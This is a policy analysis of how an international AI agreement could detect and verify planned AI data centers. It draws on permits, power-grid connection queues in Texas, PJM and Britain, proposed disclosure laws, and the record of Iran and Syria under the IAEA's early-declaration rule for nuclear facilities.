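xAI announced its Colossus data center before the chips were running, and reporters, campaigners and satellite companies all followed it. Someone who watched every source would have known about it in June 2024. But even in a country with a free press and well-funded environmental lawyers, a foreign government that relied on the county's permits would have learned of the turbines a year late.

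In a similar case in New Jersey, journalists flew a thermal camera over the DataOne site in Vineland, the largest AI data center planned in the state, and found at least 45 of its 62 gas generators running. None of them had a permit, according to Floodlight's *One of East Coast’s largest data centers accused of ‘violating federal law'*.

### Hidden owners and quick permits

A developer can obey every rule and still be hard to identify. Cleanview, a company that sells data on energy projects, explains in *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* that developers operate through holding companies with unrevealing names for as long as they can. Meta used one called Wildcat LLC. Cleanview still found many projects, partly through the state environmental permits required for their generators. An analyst could therefore learn that a 200-megawatt site was planned without knowing whether a frontier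 AI developer was behind it.

Developers often ask local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements before discussing a site, so the people who know most about the project cannot talk about it. This would matter less under a treaty, because a contract cannot normally excuse anyone from a legal duty to report. A host government that passed a reporting law would get the information, but outsiders who rely on leaks and public meetings have no right to it.

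Fast-track permits do more damage to the public record. The Texas Tribune reports that the developers of the Stargate site in Abilene got permission in 2024 for 10 gas turbines and 62 diesel generators through "permits by rule" and "standard permits", which Texas designed for small polluters and which involve little or no public notice. Under these permits, the site may emit more than 1.6 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. Crusoe, the developer, says it will use the turbines only for backup. At least 38 data centers in Texas have received such minor permits since 2024, according to Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used to build*.

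Virginia's air permits can be public and still go unnoticed. Cleanview uses the state's published list of issued air permits, yet Sierra Club's *Amazon's Secret Coal Plant in Northern Virginia* (2026) complains that the state issued most of Amazon's generator permits there over the last three years "almost entirely in secret". Both can be true if the public can read about a permit only after officials have granted it. That is too late for neighbors to object, but it may be early enough for a foreign analyst, because the developer still has to build the site.

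### Other countries' records

The European Union has the most systematic reporting scheme. Since 2024 it has required data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to report every year on matters such as floor area, energy and water use, and waste heat. The threshold is low enough to include any large AI cluster. Each report covers the year that has just ended, so planned data centers do not appear. The rules also exempt sites that serve only defense or civil protection, and they do not require data centers to report their chips. Because the EU publishes only combined figures, outsiders would learn more from local planning files and from the pollution permits that European law requires for very large banks of generators.

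Chinese records can be surprisingly specific. In July 2025 Bloomberg News reported that authorities in Xinjiang and Qinghai had approved 39 data centers whose developers intended to install more than 115,000 NVIDIA chips, most of them types the United States had banned from sale to China. The reporters worked from investment approvals, tender documents and company filings. A Chinese tender may name the chips because bidders have to know what to supply, while an American air permit would not.

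But these records exist because Chinese local governments want investment and state-linked buyers must invite bids. The central government could stop publishing them, and a secret military cluster would presumably never go to open tender. An approval is also weak evidence that anyone will build the site or get the chips. Chinese sites are also a little harder to interpret in overhead images than American ones, because their substations are often inside a rectangular building.

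In the Gulf, outsiders depend mostly on announcements and satellite images. Khazna, an Emirati developer, announced in October 2024 that it would build the region's largest data center in Ajman. The Federation of American Scientists compared official statements about Ajman and Colossus with satellite images and found inconsistencies. It concluded that nobody should rely on official timelines, permits or company publications alone. Substations in the Emirates may also be indoors because of the heat, which would hide them from satellites. If the government does split its AI campus into smaller, hardened sites, both announcements and images will become less useful.

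These differences are the main political weakness of relying on public records. The United States has most of the world's AI computing capacity and also some of the most open permit files. China could follow American construction through public records, while American analysts would have to depend more on satellites and spies. Because the United States already publishes this information, it would lose little by agreeing to declare its sites, and it would gain a Chinese list in return. For the same reason, China has less to gain from a treaty duty and might prefer to leave things as they are.

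### Bills that would require disclosure

Some American politicians want developers to disclose more, for reasons unrelated to arms control. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Data Center Site Selection Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by New Jersey Democrat LaMonica McIver, would require a developer to disclose an AI data center's location, resource needs and environmental impact at least 180 days before taking any "definitive step" to establish it. The text on her website, dated March 27, 2026, still has blanks for the bill's number and committee, and Congress does not appear to have passed it.

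The list of definitive steps could help treaty drafters, who would have to define the decision to build. The steps are signing a purchase agreement, a long lease or an option on land set aside for an AI data center; signing a binding contract for high-voltage power; beginning to grade or excavate the site; submitting the final site plan; receiving a critical environmental permit; and placing non-cancellable orders for generators or chillers. Each step leaves a dated document or a visible change on the ground. The first step to occur would set the deadline.

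The deadline would be extremely early. If the first step is an option on land, the developer would have to announce the site six months before securing the right to buy it. Even modified Code 3.1 does not require notice that early. The bill also sets no minimum size, so an office that fitted out one room with AI servers might have to send a press release, post signs and pay an independent firm for an environmental study.

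The bill would also limit non-disclosure agreements while a developer is establishing the site and ban those with government bodies altogether. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce the rules as it does those against unfair or deceptive business practices. Separate companies behind the same project would have to issue one joint disclosure, and each would be liable for all of it. The bill does not expressly require the disclosure to name the companies, so a developer might still try to use a holding company with an unrevealing name.

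A law like this would serve much of the purpose of a treaty declaration for sites in the United States, and any foreign government could read the results. But the United States would have no duty to other states to keep publishing them. Congress could repeal the law, or a court could strike it down, whereas a treaty would at least give other states grounds to complain if publication stopped. Other states would also get only the information American voters had wanted, such as water use and noise, and would have to estimate the number of chips themselves.

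## Whether power-grid connection queues show what will be built

A developer usually asks for power at about the same time as it secures land, so its request to the local utility may be the earliest official record of a new AI data center. A foreign government could use these requests to learn of another country's plans years ahead if they were public and reliable, but the public sees little more than totals, and developers may never build most of the projects behind them. In June 2026, customers waiting for power in Texas had requested more than five times the most power the state's main grid has ever delivered at once.

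### From a request to live power

The steps for connecting to the grid are similar in most places, but Texas documents them unusually well. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid that serves most of the state. Utilities own the wires, and a developer applies through the utility that serves its proposed site.

A connection request states how many megawatts the customer wants, where, and by when. Until the rules changed in 2026, a company could join the queue by filling in an information form, according to Texas Public Radio's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy* (2026).

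Engineers then study whether the existing lines and substations can carry the extra load and what the utility would have to add. ERCOT used to review these studies one project at a time, under a process meant for a queue of 40 to 50 projects. It received 225 new requests in 2025 and 198 in the first quarter of 2026, according to *Interconnection and Grid Analysis Update*, a presentation to its board (Billo, 2026). Each new request nearby changed the results for projects already studied, so studies went out of date almost immediately.

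In June 2026, Texas regulators approved a combined study of many projects, and ERCOT named the first round Batch Zero. According to ERCOT's *New Batch Connection Process for Large Electricity Users* (2026), many projects with finished studies enter as "base load" and keep the capacity they already had. Others enter as "studied load", and the new study determines how much capacity they get. In *ERCOT Update*, Vegas (2026), ERCOT's chief executive, told a state Senate committee that each project would receive an allocation for every year from 2028 to 2032. A developer may therefore get less power than it asked for, or get it later, and have to resize the site.

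To enter Batch Zero, most developers had to post financial security of $50,000 per megawatt. That is $50 million for a one-gigawatt campus, or about 0.1% of the $50 billion or more it costs to build. This might be a burden for a speculator who holds an option on a field, but not for a large technology company that wants to keep a spare site.

After the study, the developer signs an agreement with the utility and takes on the cost of the connection. Once the equipment is in place, ERCOT approves the site to energize, often one phase at a time.

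| Step in Texas | What the utility and ERCOT learn | What the public can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Customer, location, megawatts, target date | A larger total |
| Study | Electrical design, proof of control over the site, similar requests elsewhere in Texas | Total megawatts at each stage of review |
| Deposit | Whether the customer can post the money | Number of eligible projects and their combined size |
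| Agreement | Final megawatts and a yearly schedule | Nothing, unless the customer announces it |
| Energizing | Actual power use | Total approved and total in use |

ERCOT publishes a monthly list of proposed power plants, project by project, so anyone can look up a planned solar farm. For data centers, it instead sends the details to the utilities and the customers. Vegas told the same committee in April that ERCOT would start sending utilities regular status reports on the large loads in their areas, and that it was building a portal where each customer could see its own project. When ERCOT sorted the Batch Zero projects in September, it notified the utilities of the results, according to its *Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers* (2026), but the public notice named no customers.

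Customers in the queue sometimes identify themselves. Core Scientific, a bitcoin miner that has moved into hosting AI computing, announced that ERCOT had conditionally classed 300 megawatts at its Pecos site as base load and another 300 as studied load, according to The Energy Mag's *Core Scientific Gets Conditional ERCOT Status for 1 GW at Texas Sites* (2026). Core Scientific had a reason to announce this because it needs to impress investors, which a private developer working for a secret tenant does not.

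### Texas, PJM and Great Britain

The Texas queue held 63 gigawatts at the end of 2024 and about 226 gigawatts in November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* (2025). By June 2026 it had reached about 474 gigawatts, of which Vegas put the data centers' share at roughly 90%. Most of these requests are at an early stage. ERCOT (2026) broke down the queue in April, when it stood at 445.8 gigawatts:

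| Stage in April 2026 | Gigawatts | Share of the queue |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted | 321 | 72% |
| Under ERCOT review | 93.7 | 21% |
| Study requirements met | 22 | 5% |
| Approved to energize but not operating | 3.2 | 0.7% |
| Observed in operation | 5.9 | 1.3% |

The 321 gigawatts include megawatts that ERCOT reviewed but did not approve. ERCOT keeps counting them until someone finds a way to connect them or the customer cancels, which makes the total even less useful as a forecast.

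PJM, the largest grid operator in the United States, covers all or part of thirteen states and Washington, DC, including the data center cluster in Northern Virginia. It has no single public queue of large loads to compare with the Texas total. Its member utilities receive the connection requests and tell PJM how much load they expect, which PJM uses in its forecast. In 2025, PJM expected peak demand to grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, about 30 of them from data centers. Such a forecast is more useful than a raw queue if the utilities have already removed the weakest requests, but outsiders can't see which ones they kept.

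PJM publishes details of individual projects, which the Texas totals lack. When a utility needs a new substation for a customer, it presents the need at a public planning meeting. The slides often give the county, the expected megawatts and the date, and describe the customer only as a data center. A foreign analyst could match such a slide to land records or cleared ground and learn the site's location and size well before the building was finished.

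Ofgem, Great Britain's energy regulator, reported that requests to draw power from the grid had grown from 41 gigawatts in November 2024 to 125 gigawatts in June 2025. About 140 data center projects accounted for some 50 gigawatts, more than the country's peak demand of about 45. The system operator's public register lists companies with rights to feed power into the transmission grid, so a data center that only draws power does not appear in it.

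### A check on the Texas total

Data center developers in one American state have asked for about 427 gigawatts, or 90 percent of the 474 gigawatts requested there. That is nearly eight times the average power use of all the world's data centers in 2025, which was about 55 gigawatts, based on an estimated 485 terawatt-hours of electricity for the year.

The comparison is loose, because requested capacity is the most that a customer may draw at any moment, often at a date several years away, while average use is what data centers actually consumed, averaged over a year. Few data centers run at their limit all the time. But even if the Texas sites drew 60% of their requested capacity on average, they would use about 256 gigawatts, more than four times what the world's data centers averaged in 2025.

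The total of 427 gigawatts also looks implausible when converted to chips. At the Abilene site's ratio of a little over 2 kilowatts per chip, it could supply roughly 200 million GB200s. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips of all kinds worldwide. Some of the planned sites would hold ordinary servers, and chip production is growing fast, but filling the sites by the early 2030s would still take an enormous expansion of chip manufacturing.

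In April, ERCOT published a preliminary forecast of 367,790 megawatts of peak demand by 2032, but acknowledged that actual growth would probably be lower. Thomas Gleeson, chair of the Public Utility Commission of Texas, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here" (Kern 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*).

### Why developers ask for more than they will build

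Some of the excess comes from serious companies. A developer that needs one site with a gigawatt of power doesn't know which utility will offer it soonest, so it applies in several places and builds at the best one. BIC Magazine's *Texas grid sees 233 GW in data center requests* (2026) gives the example of a developer with five applications of 1 gigawatt each. Such a developer may want only one of the five, and may also have applied in Ohio and Oklahoma, where ERCOT would not see those requests.

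Other requests come from speculators, who get a place in line for a piece of land. They hope to sell the site to a data center company, because a promise of power makes land far more valuable. They may have no financing, tenant or plan to build anything themselves. Matthew Boms, who directs a Texas energy trade group, told Texas Public Radio that ERCOT and the state's regulators have to separate "real projects from paper projects".

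A treaty that required a declaration when a developer asked for power would cover all of these requests. The United States might have to declare hundreds of sites in Texas alone, and a rival that assumed they would all be built would conclude that the country was preparing a vast increase in computing power. A government could also draw attention away from a real site by listing it among many others.

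### How many requests end in a working site

Nobody appears to have followed a group of data center requests from application to completion, as researchers have done for power plants. Dividing the 5.9 gigawatts in operation by the whole Texas queue gives 1.3%, but that isn't a completion rate, because most of the requests are less than two years old and their developers have hardly had time to build.

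The late stages offer somewhat better evidence. According to ERCOT's overview for June 2026, customers had approval to energize 8,926 megawatts, but the sum of each customer's highest recorded use that month was only 3,966 megawatts, or 44%. (The 5.9 gigawatts in the April table is higher because it counts each customer's highest use in any month so far.) In the autumn of 2025, ERCOT (2025) had reported 7,502 megawatts approved and 3,960 in use, so approvals rose by about 1,400 megawatts while monthly use stayed flat. Approval to energize is the last official step before operation, but it does not prove that a site is running or that it will soon run at full size.

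The best long-term record of connection requests is for power plants, which are only an analogy for data centers. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory studied American power projects that requested a grid connection between 2000 and 2018. By the end of 2023, only 19% of them, with 14% of the capacity, were operating. If data centers in Texas also completed 14% of their capacity, developers would build about 60 of the 427 gigawatts requested.

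That estimate deserves little weight. The true rate could be higher, because a technology company with billions to spend is a stronger backer than most solar farms had. It could also be lower, because most of the Texas requests arrived during a rush when joining the queue cost almost nothing.

### What the new rules changed

Texas passed Senate Bill 6 in 2025 to deal with the rush of connection requests. Its rules apply to loads of 75 megawatts or more. Applicants must prove that they control a site, pay for most of the grid upgrades they need and accept being cut off in an emergency. They must also disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in Texas and pay a $100,000 fee, which is trivial for anyone planning a gigawatt project. BIC Magazine expected the fee to shrink the queue, which stood at 233 gigawatts early in 2026, but the queue had doubled by June.

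The conditions for entering Batch Zero excluded more of the requested power. By late July, requests totaled close to 500 gigawatts. About 274 gigawatts, across 315 projects, had no qualifying study, and developers of another 47 projects never submitted the computer model that ERCOT needs to simulate their equipment. According to preliminary figures that Vegas gave the Senate committee, about 205 gigawatts remained eligible, still more than twice the grid's record demand.

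The federal government has tried to set standard terms elsewhere. In October 2025 the US Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to write rules by the end of April 2026 for connecting loads above 20 megawatts to the interstate transmission grid. His proposal called for standard study deposits, evidence that a project is ready and penalties for withdrawing. It dealt with costs and reliability, not publishing customers' names. Texas would be largely unaffected, because most of ERCOT's business is outside FERC's jurisdiction. In December 2025 FERC also ordered PJM to write clearer rules for data centers that share a site with a power plant.

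The biggest change in disclosure came on August 3, 2026, when Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centers in the queue before any more could connect. According to Patel's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026), regulators could refuse to connect projects that did not disclose their ownership, finances, water use and effects on the community. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* adds that the governor asked about on-site generation and cooling technology, which an AI inspector would also want to know.

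Regulators conceded to a state House committee in August that they had no explicit authority to require answers to the community questions and would rely on voluntary statements from developers, according to Holland & Knight's *Data Center Industry Responds In Wake Of Texas' Dynamic Regulatory Changes* (2026). Yet by early December, 95% of the projects had responded to a survey of more than 250 questions, evidently because developers thought their power supply depended on it.

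Developers are much less willing to share details publicly than in confidence. ERCOT promised to keep individual answers confidential, then asked the developers of more than 400 projects for permission to publish each project's energy and water use, noise levels and GPS coordinates. Six projects had agreed by December 3, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). An ERCOT official thought developers were worried about revealing exact locations, so ERCOT now asks only for the county. It will not publish the names of those who refuse. ERCOT planned to finish the audit by December 10.

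This evidence suggests that a host government can collect the information a treaty would need, but that others would have trouble getting it. In Texas, a public authority collected owners, locations and planned megawatts from hundreds of developers in about four months. But the grid operator that holds this information has promised to keep it confidential, and the US State Department would need a law to get it. Foreign analysts who relied on developers to volunteer the information would have learned of only six projects.

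### Sites that never join the queue

A data center missing from the queue is a more dangerous error for an AI agreement than a false entry, which an observer can investigate and discard. When regulators approved the batch rules, ERCOT explained that its process generally does not cover a data center with its own power plant and no grid connection, although such a data center may still have to register with the state's utility commission.

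Abbott's pause left the same gap. It did not cover sites that generate their own power and don't need the grid, according to Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026). It also did not cover approved sites already under construction or sites in parts of Texas outside ERCOT's area. The pause may have widened the gap. Mondaq's legal note on the pause, *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections And The ERCOT Batch Zero* (2026), advised developers in a hurry to consider options that avoid ERCOT's process. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised her own moratorium after she takes office in January 2027, which could have the same effect.

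Projects that bypass the queue may be among the most likely to be built. Kern argues that the projects being built in Texas have their own power and a customer, and mentions a plant that Chevron is building for Microsoft with no grid connection. Developers who most want to train models early have the strongest reason to avoid a study that allocates power only from 2028. xAI made an extreme version of the same choice when it used gas turbines at Colossus.

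A government could deliberately keep a data center out of the connection queue by building it inside a power plant. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed et al., 2024) lists energy monitoring among ten ways to detect unauthorized data centers or training runs, and identifies this placement as a way to evade it. Grid records would show at most that the plant was selling less electricity than it could produce. The paper also suggests that states might obtain grid data by espionage. A spy with access to ERCOT's files would see customers' names, but would learn nothing about a site that had never applied for a connection.

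A substantial cluster could also fall just below the threshold for Texas's large-load rules, which is 75 megawatts, or enough for about 35,000 GB200 chips at the Abilene ratio. The audit does include customers asking for between 25 and 75 megawatts, and ERCOT knew of 157 of them as of April. AI data centers that use existing connections are harder to detect. The owner of a bitcoin mine, for example, can replace its machines with AI servers without drawing more power, so it may not need to request anything.

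Grid applications can reveal even data centers that have their own power supply. In December 2025, Ireland's energy regulator adopted rules that require a new data center seeking a grid connection to provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match the power it requests. The developer still has to apply, so the authorities learn about the data center and its generation or storage together. The rules do not cover a site that stays off the grid entirely.

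### What would confirm a request

A single anonymous request shows only that somebody has asked for a certain amount of power in a certain area by a certain year. The request may be a duplicate or speculative, and it doesn't show whether the data center would hold AI chips. A sudden rise in requests in one county might still be worth following up, because analysts would then know where to order satellite images.

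During its review, ERCOT asks a sample of applicants for documents that support their claims: purchase orders for equipment with long delivery times, land contracts and approvals, construction agreements, and agreements with the companies that will use the site. These documents are a better guide to what will be built than the queue itself. A host government could require the same documents before it declared a project to its treaty partners. The agreement with the end user would be the most useful, because it could identify an AI developer behind a holding company.

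Outsiders rarely see these documents and have to look for their effects. A company's statement to investors can help, as when Oracle said in September 2026 that six of Abilene's eight buildings had been delivered, but it usually comes late. Before then, the most convincing sign is probably a connection request that matches a large substation under construction beside cleared land. Somebody must have ordered the substation's transformers long before, and a speculator would not spend that money. For a site without a grid connection, an analyst would have to look for a new gas pipeline and a row of turbines.

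## Whether an early-declaration rule binds a reluctant state: Iran and Syria

Foreign analysts can learn about a data center from permits or grid requests only if the host government leaves those records open. A treaty duty to declare is meant to work even when the government would rather keep its plans secret. Iran has tested such a duty more than any other state. It has twice accepted modified Code 3.1, which requires a state to declare a nuclear facility as soon as it decides to build one, and has twice stopped applying it. By Iran's own account, the rule has applied to it for about nine of the nearly 24 years since it first agreed. Syria never renounced its duty to declare, but built a reactor without declaring it.

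### Natanz, and a first acceptance

In August 2002, an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Enrichment raises the share of the type of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. The centrifuges that do this can make fuel for a power station or, if they enrich the uranium further, material for a bomb.

Iran had not declared the plant, but the original Code 3.1 still applied to Iran, so it could say that its declaration was not due until 180 days before the first uranium arrived. The failures that the IAEA reported in June 2003 concerned uranium that Iran had imported and processed in secret, not the construction of the plant.

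Iran accepted modified Code 3.1 in February 2003, eleven years after the IAEA's Board took note of the new deadline. At first the rule seemed to work, because inspectors learned of one of Iran's most sensitive projects in advance. In May 2003, Iran told the agency that it intended to build a heavy-water research reactor near Arak, a type well suited to making plutonium, and it began construction the following year.

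### The 2007 suspension and the plant at Fordow

In March 2007, days after the UN Security Council tightened its sanctions, Iran informed the IAEA that it was suspending the modified code and returning to the 1976 version because parliament had never ratified the change. The agency did not accept the suspension. Iran also used the older rule to put off visits to the Arak reactor, even though it had already declared the site. The IAEA replied that its right to check a design does not depend on the stage of construction.

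On September 21, 2009, Iran told the IAEA in a letter that it was building a second enrichment plant. Four days later, the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that they already knew about it. The plant, Fordow, was inside a mountain near Qom. Inspectors who went there in October found construction well advanced and space for about 3,000 centrifuges, but none had been installed.

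Iran said that in the second half of 2007, after suspending the modified code, it had decided to build Fordow, and that the plant would start up in 2011. Under the original rule, its letter was more than a year early. But the IAEA had satellite images showing construction at the site between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006, and some member states told the agency that design work had begun in 2006. If those states were right, Iran was planning the plant while it still accepted the duty to report it.

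Acton argued at the time that Iran was in breach whenever it began work on Fordow. Before March 2007, Iran had accepted the rule and not yet suspended it, and after that it was still bound because it had no right to suspend the rule on its own. On September 30, the IAEA's director general also said that Iran had violated its obligations.

The date still mattered politically, because Iran could present the second case as a dispute over legal texts, while the first would have been plain deception. Inspectors would have needed Iran's internal records to establish the date, since satellite images cannot show when a decision was made. For a data center, those records might belong to a private company.

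Iran said it had built Fordow as a backup because other countries were threatening to attack its existing plants. Iran was making the targeting objection to early declaration, and it had already acted on that objection. The United States bombed Fordow sixteen years later, after it had become a declared site.

In November 2009, the IAEA's Board told Iran that its failure to report the plant was inconsistent with its obligations and urged it to halt construction. In June 2010, the Security Council passed resolution 1929, which imposed new sanctions and required Iran to comply fully with its safeguards agreement, including modified Code 3.1.

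But the missed declaration was only part of the reason for these sanctions. The Council had ordered Iran in 2006 to suspend all enrichment work, so Fordow would have been illegal even if Iran had declared it on the first day. This makes it difficult to tell how harshly governments would have treated a late declaration by a state that was otherwise free to build.

### The 2015 deal and the reactors Iran announced

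In January 2016, Iran began applying modified Code 3.1 again under the 2015 nuclear deal, which limited its nuclear program in exchange for sanctions relief. Two years later, it told the IAEA that its authorities had decided to build nuclear propulsion for ships. The agency asked for details, and Iran answered that the project would involve no facility for the first five years.

Because the duty to notify began with the decision to build, the IAEA learned of a sensitive project very early, but it had nothing to inspect. An AI inspectorate could expect similar notices about computing campuses that a government had announced before anyone chose a site.

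President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018. In December 2020, Iran's parliament passed a law requiring the government to stop applying the deal's additional inspection measures unless it got relief from sanctions. Iran stopped implementing modified Code 3.1 on February 23, 2021, and has not resumed. It had also abandoned the rule in 2007, on the grounds that parliament had not approved it.

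Iran has publicly announced its later reactor plans. In June 2023, its atomic energy organization announced on its website that it had chosen locations for new power reactors and a research reactor. That November, the organization's head said excavation for the main building of another planned reactor would begin within days. Yet the IAEA has received no early design information for any of the new reactors Iran has announced, according to the director general's report of June 4, 2026, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions*. He considers this a significant obstacle to checking their designs.

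Darkhovin, in southwestern Iran, is a partial exception. In December 2022, Iranian state television announced that construction of a power reactor had begun there. The plant is now among the 22 facilities that Iran has declared to the IAEA, listed as the Karun Nuclear Power Plant. The bombing of 2025 and 2026 did not damage it, but in the months covered by the June report, Iran let inspectors into only one declared site, the power plant at Bushehr.

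The announced reactors help show what a formal declaration adds to public information. Anyone could read about them online, as they could about the Emirates' 5-gigawatt AI campus after its unveiling. But a press release does not give the IAEA drawings, an official to question about them, or a date to visit. Declaring a site that has already been announced is useful mainly because it lets inspectors start work.

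### The Isfahan plant

On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's Board found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement, because Iran had failed for years to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several places. The same day, Iran notified the agency of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iranian officials described as already built but still without its centrifuges. The IAEA asked for immediate access, and Iran agreed.

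Inspectors planned to go the next day, but Israel began bombing Iran on June 13, and the United States joined on June 22. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (November 2025), the agency cancelled the visit and by the end of June had decided to withdraw all its inspectors.

The agency therefore does not know where the declared facility is. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* (2025) places the planned site inside the tunnel complex in the mountain at Isfahan. Iran had also stored uranium enriched to as much as 60%, close to weapons grade, in the complex. In early 2026 the IAEA saw vehicles moving regularly around the tunnel entrance, but it saw them on commercial satellite images, much like those Epoch AI's researchers use to study data centers.

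In February 2026, the IAEA asked to check the plant's design and then the plant itself. Iran answered that it had come under illegal attack. The IAEA replied that inspectors could examine the design documents at the atomic energy organization's headquarters in Tehran, without going near the tunnels. Neither check had taken place by February 28, when the United States and Israel attacked again.

In a confidential report of November 13, 2026, seventeen months after the notice, the IAEA told its member states that it still did not know the plant's exact location, its status, or whether it held nuclear material, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency was "increasingly concerned" that Iran had not let it inspect the plant or see the plans.

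Iran told the IAEA that inspections could not resume while the American military threat remained, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). Deputy foreign minister Kazem Gharibabadi said that inspectors would not reach the damaged sites until the war ended for good and Iran's conditions were met, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026). On November 18, IAEA director general Rafael Grossi asked the Board for gradual, technical steps to bring inspectors back. He had said in October that nothing indicated Iran was trying to repair or rebuild the bombed facilities.

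If Iran had declared the plant when it decided to build it, inspectors could have visited during construction, and the IAEA would at least know which tunnel to ask about. This is the best support in Iran's record for early declaration, because the war removed the few months that a later deadline would have left. The case also shows that a notice alone accomplishes little, since Iran satisfied a duty to tell the agency that the plant existed and the agency learned almost nothing else.

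### Whether Iran could leave the rule alone

The IAEA bases its case on Article 39 of Iran's safeguards agreement, under which the Subsidiary Arrangements can change only by agreement between the agency and the state. In 2007, the IAEA added that the safeguards agreement has no mechanism for suspending a provision once both sides have agreed to it. It reminded Iran of Article 39 again in February 2024.

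On ratification, Acton replies that Iran's parliament had never ratified the Subsidiary Arrangements, only the safeguards agreement, which entered into force in 1974. If the modified code were invalid without a vote in parliament, the 1976 version Iran wanted to return to would be invalid too. Iran had also agreed, without asking parliament, to several changes in the arrangements as its plant at Natanz grew.

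Some lawyers, including the American law professor Daniel Joyner, have nevertheless sided with Iran. The most promising defense is probably that Iran's consent in 2003 was provisional. States sometimes apply an agreement before they ratify it, and they can normally stop by giving notice that they no longer intend to ratify. Iran signed the Additional Protocol, the agreement on wider access for inspectors, in December 2003 and applied it provisionally until February 2006, but never brought it into force.

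The wording of Iran's letter of acceptance determines whether the modified code had the same provisional status. The IAEA treats the acceptance as complete. In the agency's view, set out in its June 2026 report, Iran's failure to apply the code breaks both the safeguards agreement and resolutions of the Board and the Security Council, whereas its failure to apply the Additional Protocol breaks only the resolutions. Acton notes that people often confuse the two instruments because Iran accepted the code when it announced that it would apply the protocol.

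Since 2021, Iran has based its argument more on the 2015 deal. It promised to apply the modified code as part of a bargain, and it regards itself as free to stop because the United States left. The counterargument is that the deal repeated a duty Iran already had. If that duty dates from 2003, ending the deal returns Iran to its earlier position, when the IAEA already considered it bound.

Still, the deal may have weakened the agency's position in practice. By listing the code among Iran's concessions, the other governments made it look like something Iran could withdraw. Negotiators of an AI agreement could make the same mistake if they offered a reluctant state something, such as access to chips, in return for resuming its declarations. The state might later claim that its duty to declare lasted only as long as it received chips.

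The attacks of 2025 and 2026 gave Iran a further argument. In February 2026, it told the IAEA that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The attacks are a serious reason to keep inspectors away from damaged tunnels, and the agency acknowledges that the situation is unprecedented. They are a much weaker reason to withhold plans for new reactors, and they cannot explain the 2021 suspension, which came more than four years before the first bombs. The IAEA maintains that Iran cannot suspend the safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

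Security Council resolution 1929 gave the code a separate legal basis, because the Council can bind a state even if its parliament objects. The 2015 deal ended that resolution. The Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* (2025) reports that the resolution came back into effect on September 28, 2025, along with the Council's other resolutions on Iran from 2006 to 2010, after a request from France, Germany and the United Kingdom. Iran says their return was illegal, so this second legal basis is also disputed.

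No court or tribunal has decided between the two sides. Iran's safeguards agreement provides for arbitration of disputes about its meaning, but neither side appears to have used arbitration on Code 3.1. The IAEA's Board has sided with the agency. In a resolution of June 10, 2026, the Board stressed that Iran has a legal obligation to apply the modified code. Twenty-one members voted for the resolution, three voted against, and ten abstained. The resolution has the same title as the IAEA report it responds to, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026).

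Acton and the IAEA seem to have the stronger legal argument. The text of Article 39 is clear, and Iran's reading would let any state undo a technical arrangement it no longer liked. But the Board is a body of governments, and Iran regards it as a political opponent. An AI treaty that let partners update the declaration rules in an annex would need a neutral way to settle such a dispute, or each side would keep asserting its own reading, as Iran and the IAEA have for nearly two decades.

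### What it cost Iran to stop

For more than four years after Iran suspended Code 3.1 a second time in February 2021, the main consequence was that the IAEA reminded it of the legal position in quarterly reports, while Iran continued to announce reactors. The Board's finding of June 2025 concerned undeclared nuclear material, not Code 3.1.

The Board took more than a year to act on that finding. The IAEA's statute requires the Board to report noncompliance to the Security Council, but the Board put this off in June 2025 and at later meetings, most recently in June 2026. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with the United States, France and Germany, describes these delays as repeated chances for Iran to change course. During the last delay, Iran gave inspectors no access to any nuclear facility.

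The Board reported Iran to the UN Security Council on September 9, 2026, for the first time in 20 years (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). The vote was 23 to 3, with eight abstentions. China, Russia and Niger voted against (IntelliNews, 2026, *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council*). The report imposes no sanctions, and Russia or China could veto new ones. Iran's foreign ministry denied any noncompliance and said the attacks had caused whatever the Board called a violation.

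A missed declaration therefore led to serious pressure on Iran only when it came with something worse, such as a hidden enrichment plant or missing uranium. Governments may treat AI data centers similarly. One late notice about an ordinary campus would probably bring a letter, and treaty partners would reserve serious pressure for a site that seemed built to hide a banned training run.

### Syria's undeclared reactor

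In September 2007, Israel bombed a building in the desert near Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. Israel later said the building was a secret nuclear reactor near completion. Syria denied this, leveled the site and never fully answered the IAEA's questions. The agency did not know about the building until after the attack.

In June 2011, the Board found that Syria had broken its safeguards agreement by building a reactor without declaring it and failing to provide the design information that Code 3.1 required. The Board reported Syria to the Security Council, which took no action. Bashar al-Assad's government did not change its position, and the matter stayed on the Board's agenda for another fifteen years.

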